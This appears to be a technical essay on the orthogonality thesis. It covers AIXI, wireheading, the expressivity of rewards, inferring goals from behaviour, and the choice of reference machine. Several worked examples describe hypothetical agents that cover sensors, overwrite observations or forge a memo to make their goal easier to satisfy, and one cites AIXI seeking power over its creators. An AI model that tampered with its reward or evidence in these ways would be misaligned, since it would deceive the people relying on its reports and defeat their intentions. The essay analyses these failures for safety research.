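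u(h) = Σ P(z|h,λ(h)) v(h,z)

The sum runs over the possible histories z of the program's internal states, and v(h,z) is the value of each. In the factory, z would include the number of paperclips in the bin. If the agent has run the machine and its model gives equal probability to 59 and 61 clips, then u is 60. If it has spent 100 steps waving the card, the sensor has counted 100 clips but the model's estimate is zero, so u is 0. (Hibbard's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so strictly these figures should be divided by 100.) The interaction history h has to include the agent's actions, or the model could not account for the card.

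One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would also want accurate sensors. The agent observes a switch that is randomly set to on or off every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. At each step it predicts the next setting, getting a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also overwrite its own observations of the switch. If it leaves them alone, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it always overwrites them, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. An agent that got its utility from matching its predictions to its *observations* would overwrite the observations every time and average 1.

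Hibbard gives two such examples but no proof for agents in general. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent has no reason to keep observing once it has learned how the environment works, because it can calculate the rest. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states a related result more abstractly. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world, not on how its own senses distort that state.

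The hard part is getting the utility function to refer to that inner state, because designers have to write the function before the agent has learned its model and so cannot name a variable in the model. Hibbard suggests that they provide a specification, which might include descriptions, pictures or recordings, and an algorithm that searches the learned model for a match. A designer who wants the agent to keep John Smith healthy must describe both John Smith and health well enough for the algorithm to find them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. For a game like chess, designers know the whole model and can refer to it directly. If they know nothing about the environment, Hibbard says, they cannot define a model-based utility function.

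The algorithm could also find the wrong match. The factory model contains one variable for the clips in the bin and another for the sensor's count, and the two agree as long as nobody tampers. If the specification picks out the sensor's count, the agent will reach for the card. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model, and rightly says that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. However, even an agent with a perfect model of the factory could value the wrong part of it.

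### Learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, also starts from the problem that a reinforcement learner will change its environment to get reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted. His solution is to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and let it learn from experience which ones to take most seriously. The value of a history is then an average over the pool:

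value of h = Σ P(u|h) u(h)

Here P(u|h) is the probability, given the history, that u is the right utility function. To build the agent, the designers need a pool of utility functions that contains the one they want, and a rule for what counts as evidence for it.

The rule also needs protection from the agent. Suppose a factory's agent thinks its owners are equally likely to want paperclips or pins, and a sealed memo contains the answer. It can produce paperclips worth 0.6 a step if they want paperclips, or pins worth 1 if they want pins, and the wrong product is worth nothing. If it reads the memo and obeys, it expects 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. But it could destroy the memo unread and forge one specifying pins. If the forgery counts as good evidence under the rule, the agent will forge the memo because it values the result at 1.

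A better rule would give the forgery no weight, because the agent's history records that it wrote the memo itself. The probabilities would then stay at one half each, and the agent could expect at most 0.5 after the forgery, from making pins. It would do better to read the real memo. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* treats this kind of forgery as a separate problem from direct tampering, because the agent shifts the evidence towards a goal that is easier to satisfy rather than falsifying the score under a fixed goal.

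Learning does not remove the need for a specification either. If the functions in the pool assign value only to observations, the agent may learn which observations its owners would like and then produce them for itself. The agent will want real clips or pins only if the pool includes functions that refer to them.

### What rewards can express

Both repairs replace the reward signal. Many reinforcement learning researchers would prefer to keep it and choose the reward rule more carefully. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of some reward. How far this is true depends on what is allowed to determine the reward.

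In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the standard kind of reward, which depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on anything earlier. They imagined a designer who wants to convey a task to a learning agent. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the agent could take. They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no such reward can capture.

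A simplified version of one of their examples has a robot pass through two rooms and press the left or right button in each. Alice will accept either order as long as it presses different buttons in the two rooms. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. Both acceptable policies must earn the highest possible total, M, so

L₁ + R₂ = M and R₁ + L₂ = M

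Adding these and rearranging gives

(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = 2M

The bracketed terms are the totals for the two unacceptable policies. Neither can be more than M, so both must equal M, and the robot has no reason to avoid pressing the same button twice. Letting the two acceptable policies earn slightly different amounts doesn't help, because the two acceptable totals always add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones.

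Tasks like this are not rare. Abel and colleagues also tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

Alice's problem disappears if the reward can depend on the past. She can pay 1 in the second room if the robot presses a different button from last time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general recipe for doing this. If u is the utility of a history, then the reward for a further step t after the history h is the amount that the step adds:

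r(t;h) = u(ht) − u(h)

In the sum of these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history. The utility of the empty history is constant, so maximising total reward is equivalent to maximising u. But the agent or its trainer may have to remember the entire history to calculate the reward, which can take more memory than any real system has.

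Bowling and colleagues also show when such a memory is unnecessary. The utility of a history that begins with the step t and continues with h must have the form

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. The first step can therefore shrink the differences between possible continuations, but it can't reverse their order. In the two rooms it does reverse their order. Pressing left first makes right the better choice in the second room, and pressing right first makes left the better choice.

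Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express every goal. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in what they would do in a state the agent never reaches. They produce the same history, so any reward computed from it must be the same for both, even if Alice accepts only one of them.

Some goals also cannot be turned into numbers. The recipe assumes that a utility function exists, which requires preferences to satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. Suppose Alice puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. She prefers a safe, fast journey to a safe, slow one, but would not accept any risk of an accident, however small, to go faster. This violates the axiom of continuity, under which some small enough risk would be worth taking. No utility function represents her preferences over all such gambles, so changing from rewards to utilities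 does not help. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks for exact conditions under which the standard kind of reward can express several groups of difficult tasks, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive ones.

The single-goal objection fails for an agent that follows the recipe and computes its rewards from u, using its whole history. Such an agent has the goal u in every sense that affects its choices, and calling this "maximising reward" changes only the description. The objection does apply to AIXI, because its reward is a number that arrives with its observations, and any way of raising that number serves its goal equally well.

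### From histories to the world

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, describes a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function over histories, so it has no incoming reward to falsify. A best policy exists for every continuous utility function of this kind, so the argument does not depend on choosing a special goal, such as Ring and Orseau's goal of gaining knowledge. Wyeth and Hutter give AI safety as one motive, because AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they offered.

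Wyeth and Hutter also see advantages in assuming the worst about what follows when a history breaks off. The designer then needs a utility function for endless histories only. If a program can produce ever-better lower estimates of that function, another program can produce them for the value of the best policy, though neither program can compute how close its estimates are. Treating the break as the agent's death does not always allow such estimates of the best policy's value. Wyeth and Hutter admit that these advantages do not justify assuming the worst.

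A utility function over histories can still serve a goal about the world. Let w be the number of paperclips that actually exist at the end, and let u(h) be the number the agent should expect after the history h, given its prior. Suppose a policy leads to one of two equally likely histories, after which the agent expects 60 and 20 clips. Before it starts, it expects 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. The same averaging works for every policy, so

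expected value of w = expected value of u(h)

The policy that maximises u is therefore also the one the agent expects to produce the most paperclips. Covering the sensor does not help, because the agent expects fewer paperclips after a history in which it did so. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if u is also continuous.

This calculation assumes that w has a definite meaning in every program the agent considers, which the reader of Armstrong's draft doubted. One program might generate the right images without containing anything that resembles a factory. Someone has to decide how many paperclips each program contains. Hibbard avoids part of the problem by using only the most probable program, but he still has to specify how to find the paperclips in that one.

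The argument from a replaceable goal therefore succeeds for goals over actions and observations, provided that a continuous utility function can express them. Each of these goals has an ideal planner that pursues it as a final goal, so the single-goal objection applies only to the original AIXI. For goals about the world, the argument succeeds only if the goal has a definite meaning in each of the agent's models. It is always possible to assign a number to the states of every program, and an ideal agent exists for any assignment that makes the utility function u continuous. It is much harder to say which assignment counts paperclips, and AIXI's mathematics does not help. As Hibbard points out, people seem to do something similar when they learn what the world is like and come to care about particular things in it, such as their mothers.

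## Can capability and goals be told apart from behaviour?

In the argument from AIXI, someone specifies the utility function before the agent acts. A tester given a finished agent can observe only its behaviour. To judge how well the agent pursues its goal, the tester must first infer that goal from the same behaviour they want to judge.

Suppose a man reaches the platform every morning just after the eight o'clock train has left. He may want to catch it but be hopeless at estimating how long the walk takes, or he may want to miss it and be very good at doing so without anyone noticing. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, assuming that people choose sensibly. Under that assumption, they would infer that he wants to miss the train.

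### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. One is a reward function, R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The other is a planner, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes:

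p(R) = π

An observer has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A machine beside a conveyor belt puts every red apple in the left bin and every green apple in the right bin. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit this policy exactly.

| Planner | What the machine wants | How it chooses a bin |
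|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Apples sorted by colour | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly bad | Apples in the wrong bins | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent to reward | Nothing, or anything at all | Follows a fixed rule about colours |

The same construction works for any policy. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. A planner that always takes the most rewarding action turns R_π into π, and one that always takes the least rewarding action turns −R_π into π. A third planner ignores its reward function and always returns π, which proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that every policy is compatible with every reward function. An observer therefore can't rule out that the apple machine's goal is to paint the ceiling and that it is extremely bad at achieving it.

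Changing the machine's surroundings doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose the observer swaps the bins and the machine now puts red apples on the right. It could be a perfect planner that has adapted, a perfectly bad planner that has failed again, or a machine following a fixed rule that depends on the bins' labels. Observing an agent in many environments can narrow down its reward function if the observer knows that the agent plans perfectly, but here the observer is also trying to find out how well the machine plans.

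This ignorance matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever a helper does, it may fall short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall, because the best policy for a reward function R is the worst policy for −R. A helper that puts 70 out of 100 apples in the correct bins falls 30 short if the owner wants them there and 70 short if the owner wants them in the wrong bins. The two shortfalls always add up to 100, so one of them must be at least 50.

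### Why simplicity does not settle it

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, as AIXI does when it predicts its environment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too. Let K(p,R) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a planner and a reward function taken together, and let (p,R) be the simplest pair that fits the observed policy. A short piece of code can apply p to R and so produce π. Another short piece can turn π into the indifferent planner, p_π, and attach a reward function that is zero everywhere. If the extra code takes at most c bits, then

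K(p_π,0) ≤ K(p,R) + c

The pair on the right was the simplest available, so the indifferent planner is within c bits of the minimum. Similar code produces the perfect planner with R_π and the perfectly bad planner with −R_π, so these pairs are also close to the minimum.

A related argument applies to the pair (p, R) that describes the person correctly. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before it plans. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. A few bits of code convert either pair into the other, so their complexities are almost equal, and we can't use simplicity to tell whether the person wants to maximize R or −R.

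The proof requires a programming language in which these conversions are short. The theorem would fail in a language designed so that the digit 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a huge program. But in ordinary languages, finding the most rewarding action takes little more than a loop, and reversing a sign takes even less code.

The theorem shows that what Armstrong and Mindermann call "degenerate" pairs are about as simple as any, but it doesn't show whether the correct pair is equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex, because it has to specify exactly which parts of human behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner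 would have to include the size of this bias for each person and product.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Psychologists have found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. This makes the conjecture plausible, but it is hard to prove without a formal definition of the correct pair. Such a definition would probably solve the original problem. If the conjecture is true and the correct pair needs 1,000 more bits than a degenerate one, a prior that halves with every bit will give the correct pair 2^(−1000) times the weight of the degenerate one.

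Other versions of simplicity do little better. Penalising explanations that take a long time to run would barely affect the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an explanation could still use a fixed rule in some situations and a tailored reward function in the others.

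People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, such as that someone running along a platform wants to catch the train. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

### Comparing an agent with random policies

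Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, is more optimistic. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function if the agent is capable enough. Her approach asks how hard it would be to do as well as the agent by chance. *PreDCA*, a blog post that summarises one of her talks, gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

g(π|U) = −log₂ Pr[V_U(ρ) ≥ V_U(π)]

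Here ρ is a policy drawn at random, U is a candidate utility function, and V_U is the utility that a policy achieves. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, then g is 10 bits. The probability that the agent's utility function is U is then proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[V_U(ρ) ≥ V_U(π)] = 2^(g(π|U) − K(U))

An observer should therefore look for a simple goal that the agent achieves unusually well. The exponent, g(π|U) − K(U), also measures how agent-like the system is.

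Suppose the apple machine sorts 100 apples correctly, and a random policy tosses a coin for each apple. Only one random policy in 2^100 does as well, so g is 100. If it takes 20 bits to specify "sorted by colour", the score is 80. If the machine's goal were instead to put the apples in the wrong bins, every random policy would do at least as well as the machine. Then g would be 0 and the score about −20, which makes this goal 2^100 times less probable than sorting the apples correctly. g is also 0 for a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, because all policies do equally well.

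The complexity penalty guards against goals invented to fit whatever a machine did. If a machine scatters apples without any pattern, describing their exact arrangement would take about 100 bits. If someone claimed that this arrangement was the machine's goal, subtracting those bits from g would leave nothing.

Kosoy's formula avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by adding assumptions. It assumes that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the perfectly bad planner. This is sensible, but the assumption comes from the observer, not from the agent's behaviour.

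The result also depends on how one draws the random policies. With coin tosses, a flap connected to a colour sensor gets the same score of 80 as a machine that plans. If the draw favours simple policies, the flap's rule comes up much more often. For example, if the rule takes 25 bits to describe, its probability is about 2^(−25), so g is at most about 25 and the score at most about 5. A high score then requires a policy much more complex than the goal it serves.

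Kolmogorov complexity is a poor way to measure this because it ignores computing time. A very short program could play perfect chess by trying every line of play to the end, but it would take far too long to run. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure better suited to agents with limited computing power.

She does not expect the method to find a definite goal for everything, and says there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock. She hopes the inferred goal will become more stable as the score rises. In the extreme case, she conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two different utility functions, those functions must be nearly equivalent. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the conjecture is false as stated, though another version might be true, so her reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is promising but still lacks its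 main theorem. She also accepts that the inferred utility function may be inaccurate for agents with finite scores, such as people.

### Goals as predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the predictions of a model in which the system acts at random with those of a model in which it pursues a utility function U with some degree of competence.

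The second model needs to allow for mistakes. For each level of success at U, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. When there is only one decision, this policy chooses the action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d|s) proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d in s)

The number β represents competence. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. In environments whose full state the agent can observe, the measure is

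MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n))]

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the agent actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can see cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts an 80 per cent chance that the mouse runs towards the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

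It is useful that doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged and that an agent always scores zero for an outcome it cannot influence. But MEG does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. Because β can be negative, a mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance. The two mice would then get different scores, but a mouse that wants cheese and confuses left with right would look like one that dislikes cheese.

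The model of competence also assumes that mistakes are noise. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that methods that assume noisy rationality give wrong results when errors are repeated. The man who is late for his train makes the same mistake every day, so such a method would probably infer that he wants to be late.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In the first experiment, they made the agent choose at random more and more often, and its MEG fell towards zero. In the second, they kept the agent's policy optimal but made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it in steps from one square to four. MEG for the true goal fell again, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

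An agent with an easy goal, such as sitting in a chair, therefore scores low under MEG even if it is a brilliant planner, so the score still depends on the goal. The same is true of Kosoy's g.

MacDermott and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour in the second experiment. The agent's MEG stayed high as the goal grew, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that valued only those squares predicted this very well, so the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour was narrower than its actual goal.

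MEG is particularly poor at identifying final goals, which are the subject of the orthogonality thesis. Suppose a factory manager can affect the number of paperclips only by ordering wire. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the manager will score at least as high on MEG for wire as for paperclips. This helps observers who want early evidence of a long-term plan, but they may be unable to tell what the manager wants for its own sake.

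An observer also has to choose which outcomes to consider. If the candidate utilities can refer to the agent's own actions, every policy that never chooses at random gets the maximum score, because one of those utilities rewards exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it produces. They look at effects outside the agent instead, but MEG may be misleadingly low if those effects leave out the outcome the agent cares about.

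### Tests of language models

Later work on language models makes capability and goals easier to tell apart by giving the model a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that performance on a task mostly shows capability, and that goal-directedness is the willingness to use a capability. It estimates what each model can do from its results on subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities in a larger task that involves gathering information, thinking hard or carrying out a plan. If a model can take careful measurements but doesn't take them when it needs an accurate estimate, the problem is a lack of willingness.

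This separates ability from effort only if the model tries its best on the subtasks. If it held back on those too, it would seem less able than it is, and its poor result on the larger task would look like full effort. Assuming full effort on the subtasks may often be reasonable, but it is another assumption about the model's goals.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probing, a technique for finding out what information a network's internal activity contains. The behavioural tests change the environment in controlled ways and include tasks with several goals.

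An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows why internal evidence might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand. Bob's confidence suggests that he might have an even better one, though the odds are against it. Alice stays in the game. She may want money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. Her action fits both explanations, but they correspond to different programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half.

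Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice it was, provided a variable called "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning. In a brain or a neural network the variables have no names, so the observer must also work out what they represent.

### Goals that a designer writes down

None of this refutes the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about which agents are possible. Someone who sees only the number 12 can't tell whether it came from 3 × 4 or 2 × 6, but anyone can still multiply 3 by 4. Similarly, a designer can combine a planner and a reward function of their choice and know what they are, even if no observer could recover them from the resulting policy. The AIXI construction with a replaceable u is an example.

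Even a written design needs some interpretation. Engineers often train a program to minimise a number called the loss, which is the same as maximising its negative. The same code may therefore be described as the perfect planner, with a low loss as its goal, or as the perfectly bad one, with a high loss as its goal. Nobody chooses the second description, but ruling it out requires deciding that a goal is what the mechanism steers towards. That convention is natural, and it is enough for defenders of the thesis when an agent has an explicit utility function.

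The reply is weaker for agents that nobody designed in this way. Humans and neural networks have no separate utility function, so no designer's choice settles what they want. If only behaviour could settle it, the claim that an agent wants paperclips and is brilliant at getting them would be no better supported than the claim that it wants to avoid them and is hopeless at doing so. The thesis would still be true under the first description, but it would tell us little about the agent. Someone who applies it to such systems therefore needs to explain what gives them one goal and not another, perhaps using their internal workings or Dennett's test of useful prediction.

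### What a single score can measure

The problem is more serious for the idea that one behavioural score can measure capability apart from goals. If a score depends only on an agent's policy, the perfect apple sorter and the perfectly bad one must get the same score because they have the same policy, even though one has the best possible planner and the other the worst. Such a score therefore cannot measure the quality of the planner without an assumption about the goal.

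Υ is a score of this kind, since Legg and Hutter judge every agent by the reward it earns, whatever its goal. Kosoy's measure and MEG are meant to account for the agent's goal, and they require assumptions about how agents make mistakes, which goals are simple or which outcomes matter.

A high Υ score is still evidence of ability. An agent that earns a lot of reward in many unfamiliar environments must have some way of finding out which actions bring reward, since it is very unlikely to succeed so widely by chance. This holds even if the agent wants the reward only as a means to something else. A low score is much harder to interpret, because an agent that can't find the reward and an agent that isn't looking for it may behave the same way.

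## Does the choice of reference machine or body favour some goals?

An agent's Υ score depends on the choice of reference machine, because the length of an environment's program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter later proved that the choice can move AIXI from the top of the scale almost to the bottom. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, has used their result to argue that intelligence and goals are not independent.

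### A threat that AIXI never tests

AIXI also depends on a reference machine, which sets the weights that AIXI uses as its initial probabilities for environments. Suppose the machine gives a weight of 0.99 to a strict world and 0.01 to a free one. In both, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 a round as long as it keeps pressing button A. Once the agent presses any other button, it never receives a reward again in the strict world, but receives 1 a round from then on in the free world.

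Pressing A gives an expected reward of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 a round from the strict world, plus 0.001 from the free one. Pressing anything else gives at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. AIXI therefore presses A, even if it is in the free world and could earn ten times as much. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because both worlds look identical to an agent that presses only A. After a million rounds, its probabilities are still 0.99 and 0.01. AIXI could find out which world it is in only by pressing another button, and it expects to lose all future reward if it does.

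Leike and Hutter show how to build a prior like this around any computable policy π. They start from an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives no reward after the first departure. Then they mix the two, using a small number ε:

ξ′ = ½ν + ½εξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, as in the example, their shares are about 0.99 and 0.01. Departing from π earns no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π unless it comes to expect almost no reward (ε or less) from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior", because fear of a world without reward makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

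A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than chance. If π predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing gets about half. Given several slot machines, it may play a bad one for ever, provided that machine pays something. The threat has no effect if AIXI maximises only the next reward, because the punishment comes later.

AIXI's final goal in the strict and free worlds is still reward, though someone watching it might conclude that it values button A for its own sake. The reference machine here changes AIXI's actions only by giving it strange beliefs.

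### Rigging the scale

The same construction affects Υ. For any reference machine, some computable policy has a Υ close to the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI copy that policy. An AIXI built with one machine can therefore score close to the minimum when Υ is computed with another.

A tester can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose the measure's reference machine so that AIXI scores low. Suppose the tester knows AIXI's first action and chooses a machine that gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment with no reward after that action and full reward after any other. AIXI then scores at most ε, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

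In another of their examples, the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, and this environment has a weight of 0.999. Every agent therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Genewein and colleagues say that approximations of AIXI, though still impractical, suggest that Υ is a continuous score, which in principle improves with more computation and data if the algorithms are right. That may be true on a sensible machine, but on this one, what an agent learns after its first move hardly affects its score.

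If agents live for a fixed number of rounds, m, there is even a reference machine that gives them all the same score. Suppose agents have two possible actions. Each program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one for each round. A 1 switches the agent's action to the other one before it reaches the environment, and a 0 leaves it alone. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so on average the agent's choices make no difference to its reward. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural, because all its programs are at least m bits long and it has to change whenever the agent's lifetime does.

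### Why a fixed number of bits is too many

Mathematicians usually play down the choice of machine because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, c, to any program. This is the invariance theorem. For universal machines U and V and any object x, it reads

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), compares two programming languages, only one of which has a built-in command for the Fibonacci sequence. Printing the first 100 Fibonacci numbers takes a single command in that language and a longer program in the other. But rewriting a program in the language without the command never requires adding more than the code for that command.

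Changing the reference machine matters little for predicting a sequence. Leike and Hutter give the standard result that a predictor with AIXI's kind of prior makes at most K(x) errors on a computable sequence x. If programs on a new machine are at most 7 bits longer, the limit rises by at most 7 errors, even for a sequence of a billion bits. Each wrong guess adds one error, and the predictor is then given the right answer.

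An agent that avoids an action never finds out what would have happened. The theorem still gives a limit on how far its score can fall, but the limit is weak. If every program is at most c bits longer on V than on U, every environment keeps at least 2^(−c) of its weight, so

Υ_V(π) ≥ 2^(−c) Υ_U(π)

When c is 7, an agent that scores 0.9 on U is guaranteed only about 0.007 on V. Leike and Hutter calculate that ordinary programs are at most −log₂ ε bits longer, rounded up, on the dogmatic machine, which is also 7 bits when ε = 0.01. They conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

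A tester could try to exclude rigged machines by requiring a natural one, meaning that it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This would limit the bias, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this choice. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with short simulations more probable, and looked for a stable long-run share for each machine, but no stable shares exist.

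*The Wrong Razor* (2026), also by Bennett, gives another reason to doubt that simplicity can single out a machine. It shows that for finitely many hypotheses, almost any set of beliefs counts as a preference for simplicity in some code. For example, someone who gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can name them 0, 10 and 110. These names are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, which gives the hypotheses simplicity weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and each probability is within a factor of two of its weight. The same method works whenever every hypothesis has some chance of being true, so a person with very odd beliefs can still claim to follow Occam's razor.

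### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration, which leaves the biases of its prior in place. One remedy is BayesExp, an agent that explores more. On average over time, its expected reward approaches the best still available, in every computable environment and whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where the best available reward may be tiny. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

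In the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter proposes a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls to make it try different actions. In the free world, one forced press of another button would rule out the strict world. But a different reference machine could favour a world that tolerates departures for the first thousand rounds and punishes them afterwards. The operator would therefore need some idea of the agent's prior to know how long training should last.

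These remedies make an agent's behaviour depend less on its own machine, but the tester's choice of machine still determines the scores.

### Bennett's argument from the body

Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, takes the dependence on a machine as the starting point for an attack on the thesis itself. His argument has four steps:

1. An agent's performance depends on its reference machine. Changing the machine can make AIXI behave arbitrarily well or badly.
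2. The machine is a form of embodiment, because it interprets everything AIXI does and so determines it. The same is true of all agents.
3. No body is neutral. Every body is biased towards some goals over others.
4. Intelligence therefore depends on the body, and the body favours certain goals, so intelligence and goals are not independent.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that AI theorists who treat software as a mind acting on the world through hardware repeat the mistake of philosophical dualists, who hold that mind and body are separate substances. Suppose a program outputs 1 at every step. One interpreter turns each 1 into a press of button A, and another turns it into a press of button B. If only button A gives a reward, the same program is perfect with the first interpreter and useless with the second. Bennett therefore considers claims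 about how intelligent the program is by itself to be subjective. He would describe the whole agent as part of its environment, and he regards the orthogonality thesis as another case of the same dualism.

The claim about AIXI in step 1 is a theorem, but it doesn't extend to every agent in the same way. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a policy, which specifies an action for every history, so an interpreter can't change what it does. A new reference machine changes only the policy's score. Bennett's point applies to programs, which need an interpreter to have a policy.

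The word "embodiment" in step 2 also doesn't fit AIXI well. AIXI's reference machine determines its prior, which is more like an upbringing than a body. A woman who has learned from childhood that everyone outside her valley is murderous may never leave it, even if her identical twin, raised elsewhere, travels the world. Comparing the reference machine to a body is fairer for physical agents, because a brain or a chip makes some patterns easier to represent than others and so influences what its owner will learn.

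Step 3 is plausible for both machines and bodies. Υ weights goals by the length of their programs, so a machine with a particular irregular pattern of switches as a built-in command would make that pattern a simple goal. A fish's body is better for swimming than for climbing. Bennett adds that every body can be optimal for the right goal, as a brick is for staying where it is. However, a body that suits a goal need not make its owner want to pursue that goal. A very short man may long to be a basketball star and have no interest in being a jockey.

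### Can a biased body exclude a goal?

Even if every step so far is right, the conclusion depends on what "independent" means. Suppose engineers build two robots and give each the best possible plan for each of two goals. The scores might look like this:

| | Delivering parcels by road | Surveying coral reefs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with wheels | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Robot with fins | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On either body, the score depends heavily on the goal, so goals and scores are not statistically independent. Still, all four robots are possible, and each goal has a body that serves it well. Armstrong and Bostrom defend theses about which agents can exist, so a bias that makes some pairings score worse doesn't refute either thesis. To refute one, Bennett would need a goal that no body could serve well, or that no highly intelligent agent could have.

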